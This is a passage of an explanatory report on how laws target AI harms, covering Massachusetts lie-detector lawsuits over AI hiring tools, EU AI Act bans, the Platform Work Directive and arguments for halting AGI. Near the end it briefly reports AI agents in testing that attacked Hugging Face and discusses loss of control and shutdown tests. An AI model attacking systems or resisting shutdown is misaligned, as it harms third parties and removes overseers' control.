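A limit on building general systems addresses only the harms that come from generality, or from abilities that nobody can confine to one use. Sterilisation laws, stopwatches and lie detectors did harm in other ways. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because that comparison is about what a technology makes possible for anyone who has it.

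### A video interview as a lie detector

Around January 2021, Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job with the pharmacy company CVS in Massachusetts. CVS had him record answers to interview questions using HireVue's software and did not hire him. Baker sued, arguing in his *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the interview was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts forbids employers to give.

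State law defines such a test as one that uses "a polygraph or any other device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or judge someone's honesty. The test only has to purport to do this, so an employer can't avoid the ban by showing that the test doesn't work.

According to the complaint, HireVue's interviews could include questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" HireVue sent the recordings to Affectiva, a company whose software analyses faces and voices, and gave employers a score for each applicant. HireVue had said on its website that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection". No court tested these allegations. The complaint also quotes a law journal article saying that HireVue had used facial expressions "up until recently", so it is unclear whether anyone analysed Baker's face.

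Baker claimed that the technology was a lie detector, not just that it was like one. The legislature had defined lie detectors by their purpose rather than their parts, so he didn't need to show that a webcam resembles a polygraph.

The outcome is easy to misread because CVS asked the court to dismiss only Baker's claim about a missing notice. Massachusetts job applications must state that lie detector tests are illegal. CVS argued that applicants had no right to sue over the notice and that Baker had suffered no real injury. It did not contest the claim that it had used a lie detector, according to the opinion in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* on FindLaw.

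Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments in February 2024. She drew an analogy about the injury rather than the interview. In a 2021 case, the US Supreme Court had ruled against a man who received all the information he was entitled to, but in the wrong format, and who could not point to any consequence. Saris found that Baker, by contrast, had received no notice at all, and that a notice would have made him look at the interview more critically. These differences mattered because they concerned the reason for the earlier ruling.

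*Baker v. CVS* settled that July, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). It therefore set no precedent for treating AI interviews as lie detectors, although it encouraged similar lawsuits.

### What later judges decided

Another applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, sued JPMorgan Chase over the same software. In October 2025 a federal judge dismissed his claim that he had taken a lie detector test, because he had not plausibly alleged that the bank used the interview to judge honesty. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025) quotes the judge's example of an employer who gives applicants an IQ test because they believe people with certain IQs are deceitful. That employer would probably break the law, however silly the belief, but an ordinary IQ test is not a lie detector. HireVue tailors its scores to each employer, so JPMorgan could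 have used them for many lawful purposes.

This is a sensible reading of the statute. If a device counted as a lie detector whenever someone could use it to judge honesty, almost every device would be one. But the reading puts applicants in a difficult position, because they usually can't know why an employer wanted a score until they have sued and obtained its documents. Saint Cyr appealed, and the judges who heard the case in July 2026 seemed doubtful that the software was a lie detector, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*.

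In February 2026, a judge let Justin Korn continue his case against Amazon over a written questionnaire for job applicants. Applicants rated statements about matters such as planning and persistence. Amazon told them that it used "mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to fabricate answers, as HR Dive reports. The judge ruled that this could plausibly make the questionnaire a lie detector test. Two weeks earlier, another applicant had lost a similar case against AT&T. *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* (Manganis, 2026) reports that the judge there rejected the argument that a test becomes a lie detector when the employer tells people to answer honestly.

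A questionnaire that checks for cheating may therefore count as a lie detector in Massachusetts, while a video interview that scores personality may not. This distinction poorly reflects what was wrong with the polygraph. An examiner inferred a hidden state of mind from weak signs, nobody had a better test to check the result, and the person could lose a job. A video score for "personal stability" can have all these features even if it doesn't assess whether the applicant is lying.

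Employers can also avoid the law by changing how they describe a test, without changing the test itself. The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?* advises them not to describe personality tests as verifying truthfulness. The advice is prudent, since the law sets minimum damages of $500 per violation, so 10,000 applicants could claim $5 million.

Judges face the same choice of comparisons with chatbots. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post, because someone else wrote the material. Maas explains that a company might get some of this protection if courts compare its chatbot to a search engine, but not if they treat the chatbot as the author of its answers. The second comparison is better when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, because a search engine doesn't do that when it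 links to a newspaper.

### The European Union's bans

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several uses of AI. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four of the bans are relevant to comparisons with eugenics and lie detectors.

- Social scoring: nobody may use AI to rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personality if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A bank can still look at an applicant's record of repaying loans.
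- Crime prediction: nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime.
- Biometric categorisation: nobody may use AI to work out from biometric data, such as a face, a person's race, sexual orientation or sex life, whether they belong to a trade union, or what their political, religious or philosophical views are. The ban doesn't cover the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric data, and there is a further exception for law enforcement.
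- Emotion inference: nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems, which includes many systems for hiring and managing workers. Companies may use these systems if they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The rules apply to examples from earlier in this report as follows.

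| System | Does one of the four bans apply? |
|---|---|
| Software that infers from a photograph that a man is gay | Yes |
| Software that predicts from a face who will commit crimes | Yes |
| PredPol's risk scores for neighbourhoods | No, because it scores places |
| Software that rates the mood in a call-centre worker's voice | Yes |
| A headband that detects a driver's fatigue | No, because fatigue is not an emotion |
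| Personality scores from job applicants' photographs | Not specifically, though such a system is high-risk |
| A warehouse system that times each worker | No, though it is high-risk if it uses AI to evaluate them |
| A chatbot that helps someone write a letter | No |

The most surprising gap concerns personality scores. An employer who infers sexual orientation from a photograph of a face breaks the law, but one who infers conscientiousness from the same photograph may not, even though that inference is no better founded. Data protection and discrimination laws may still restrict such scoring.

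The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not ban emotion inference, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Commission has since interpreted the exceptions to the later ban narrowly. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that, in the Commission's view, an employer may not use the medical exception to look for burnout or depression.

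### Where the bans came from

The preamble to the EU AI Act justifies these rules without mentioning eugenics or physiognomy. *Recital 44* states that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so systems that infer emotions are unreliable and may discriminate. The law firm Freshfields adds that the ban is meant to protect people from intrusion where there is an imbalance of power.

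The two reasons for the ban, weak science and the imbalance of power, support different rules. If weak science were the only problem, the EU would have no reason to let a shop infer its customers' emotions but not its staff's, and better software could eventually justify lifting the ban. The imbalance of power explains why the ban covers work and education, and it would remain a reason for the ban even if the software improved. The same distinction between bad science and wrong aims arises with eugenics, but lawmakers didn't need that history to draw it.

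On crime prediction, the preamble cites the presumption of innocence and the principle that people should be judged by what they actually do. That principle is as effective a reason to reject Lombroso's idea of the "born criminal" as any history of his mistakes. Individual politicians may still have had Lombroso in mind.

The Act classifies AI systems that police or border officials use as "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk rather than banning them, so governments may use them under conditions. American lawmakers made a similar distinction in the polygraph Act of 1988, which restricted private employers and exempted government agencies. The distinction is hard to justify scientifically, since a test that can't tell whether a shop assistant is lying will do no better with an asylum seeker, who may have much more to lose.

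### The amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which kept the existing bans and added two more. The new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, cover AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

These bans are good examples of rules that target the harmful property. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they should not stop developers from improving AI's general ability to make images. A company may not sell a system intended to produce the forbidden material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without adequate safeguards. The ban on use applies only to people who use a system to produce that material. Someone who makes a landscape with a poorly safeguarded image generator has therefore not broken the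 rules, though the company that sold it may have.

The Omnibus also delayed the requirements for high-risk systems in employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay matters most for systems that resemble Taylor's stopwatch, because the EU chose to regulate them rather than ban them.

### Platform workers and American employees

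The EU's Platform Work Directive, also adopted in 2024, deals more directly with algorithmic management. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union. Platforms also may not collect data about workers while they are neither working nor offering to work.

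Under the directive, a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review. This rule would be pointless if managers approved whatever the software recommended, so the directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the authority to override a decision, and protects them from punishment for doing so.

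These rules address several features that made time study and lie detectors harmful, including constant recording and decisions nobody is accountable for. They don't limit how fast a platform can expect couriers to work. They also depend on the kind of employer, so a warehouse employee at an ordinary company that uses identical software gets none of this protection from the directive.

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to make decisions about them, and would have barred employers from disciplining or firing anyone solely because of such a system's output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice requirements would apply even to businesses using innocuous tools.

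Other governments have adopted narrower duties. Nutter's *The Latest in Labor, Employment + Benefits* (2026) reports that Connecticut has joined California, Colorado and New York City in requiring employers to disclose some uses of AI, and that Massachusetts may follow. A notice is most useful when the reader can act on it. Massachusetts' lie detector notice tells applicants that an employer may not require the test. An applicant who needs the job can do little with a notice that says only that software will score the application.

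New York City also requires a yearly audit of some hiring software to compare how often the software favours applicants of different races and sexes. The audit can reveal discrimination, but it doesn't establish that the software's scores are valid. A program that picked applicants by lottery would select every group at about the same rate and pass, even though its scores would be meaningless.

### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

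A rule can be too broad because its drafters compared the source case with "AI" as a whole. Suppose a legislator concludes from the history of eugenics that employers should not use AI to make decisions about people. The resulting law would forbid both photo scores and a program that finds a shift to suit a worker's childcare. The notice requirements in SB 7 had a milder version of this problem, so Newsom's objection to them was reasonable. His objection is less convincing against the rule on dismissals, which applied only when software had the power to end someone's job. The legislature could have kept that rule and required notice only for systems that evaluate or discipline workers.

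Rules can also be too narrow because they are written for the old device. A law against stopwatches would not affect a warehouse that gets the same times from its barcode scanners. Massachusetts avoided this mistake by including "any other device" in its definition of a lie detector. But it limited the law to tests of honesty, which left out equally doubtful judgements of personality.

The EU's ban on emotion inference has a similar limit. The Commission takes it to cover only systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a person's typing rhythm. So an employer can't use AI to infer anger from a worker's voice, but the ban doesn't prevent inferring it from the words of the worker's emails. If the harm lies in giving a manager a doubtful judgement about a worker's feelings, both systems cause it. The Platform Work Directive avoids this gap because it refers to data about a worker's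 emotional state, whatever its source.

Before a law passes, people can test whether its wording matches the harm by listing cases that have the harmful property but look nothing like the old device, and cases that involve AI but lack the property. If the proposed rule misses the first group or covers the second, the wording doesn't match the harm.

### A halt to AGI or bans on certain uses

Critics who compare AGI to eugenics disagree about what should follow from the comparison. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-scoped systems instead, while other critics would stop AGI development altogether.

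The eugenics comparison supports a halt most strongly if the harmful property is the aim of replacing humanity, because no rule about hiring software or facial recognition would affect that aim. Sweden eventually compensated people it had sterilised, but it could not restore their fertility. Anyone who expects AGI to do irreversible harm has a similar reason to act before it happens. Maas points out that treating AI as a product fails to address risks during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a rule covering only products on sale would not have applied to them.

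On the other view, the history supports only bans on uses. Governments ended forced sterilisation by taking away officials' power to order it, without having to stop research on heredity. Geneticists such as Lionel Penrose even helped to show what was wrong with eugenics. A halt, like Gebru and Torres's proposal, would stop work that ranks nobody, such as AI research in mathematics, and would not affect narrow programs that judge faces.

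The second view fits the history better. Carrie Buck's sterilization depended on a label and a law that let officials act on it, and a general-purpose AI system needn't involve either. The argument for a halt depends on irreversible harm and loss of control, and no one can show from eugenics that AGI will lead to these. In Maas's survey, the question of halting AI comes up where people describe AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. They can support that description with evidence about AI systems themselves, and would lose little by leaving eugenics out.

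A government worried about the aim of replacing humanity could also forbid acts that would carry it out, such as running an AI system that people cannot shut down. Such a rule would rightly apply equally to a developer who hopes for posthumans and one who only wants to make money, because the danger is the same. But it would work only if tests could reliably show, before anyone ran the system, that people could shut it down. Doubt about those tests is a serious argument for a halt, and evidence about whether the tests are reliable has to come from AI systems, not from the history of eugenics.
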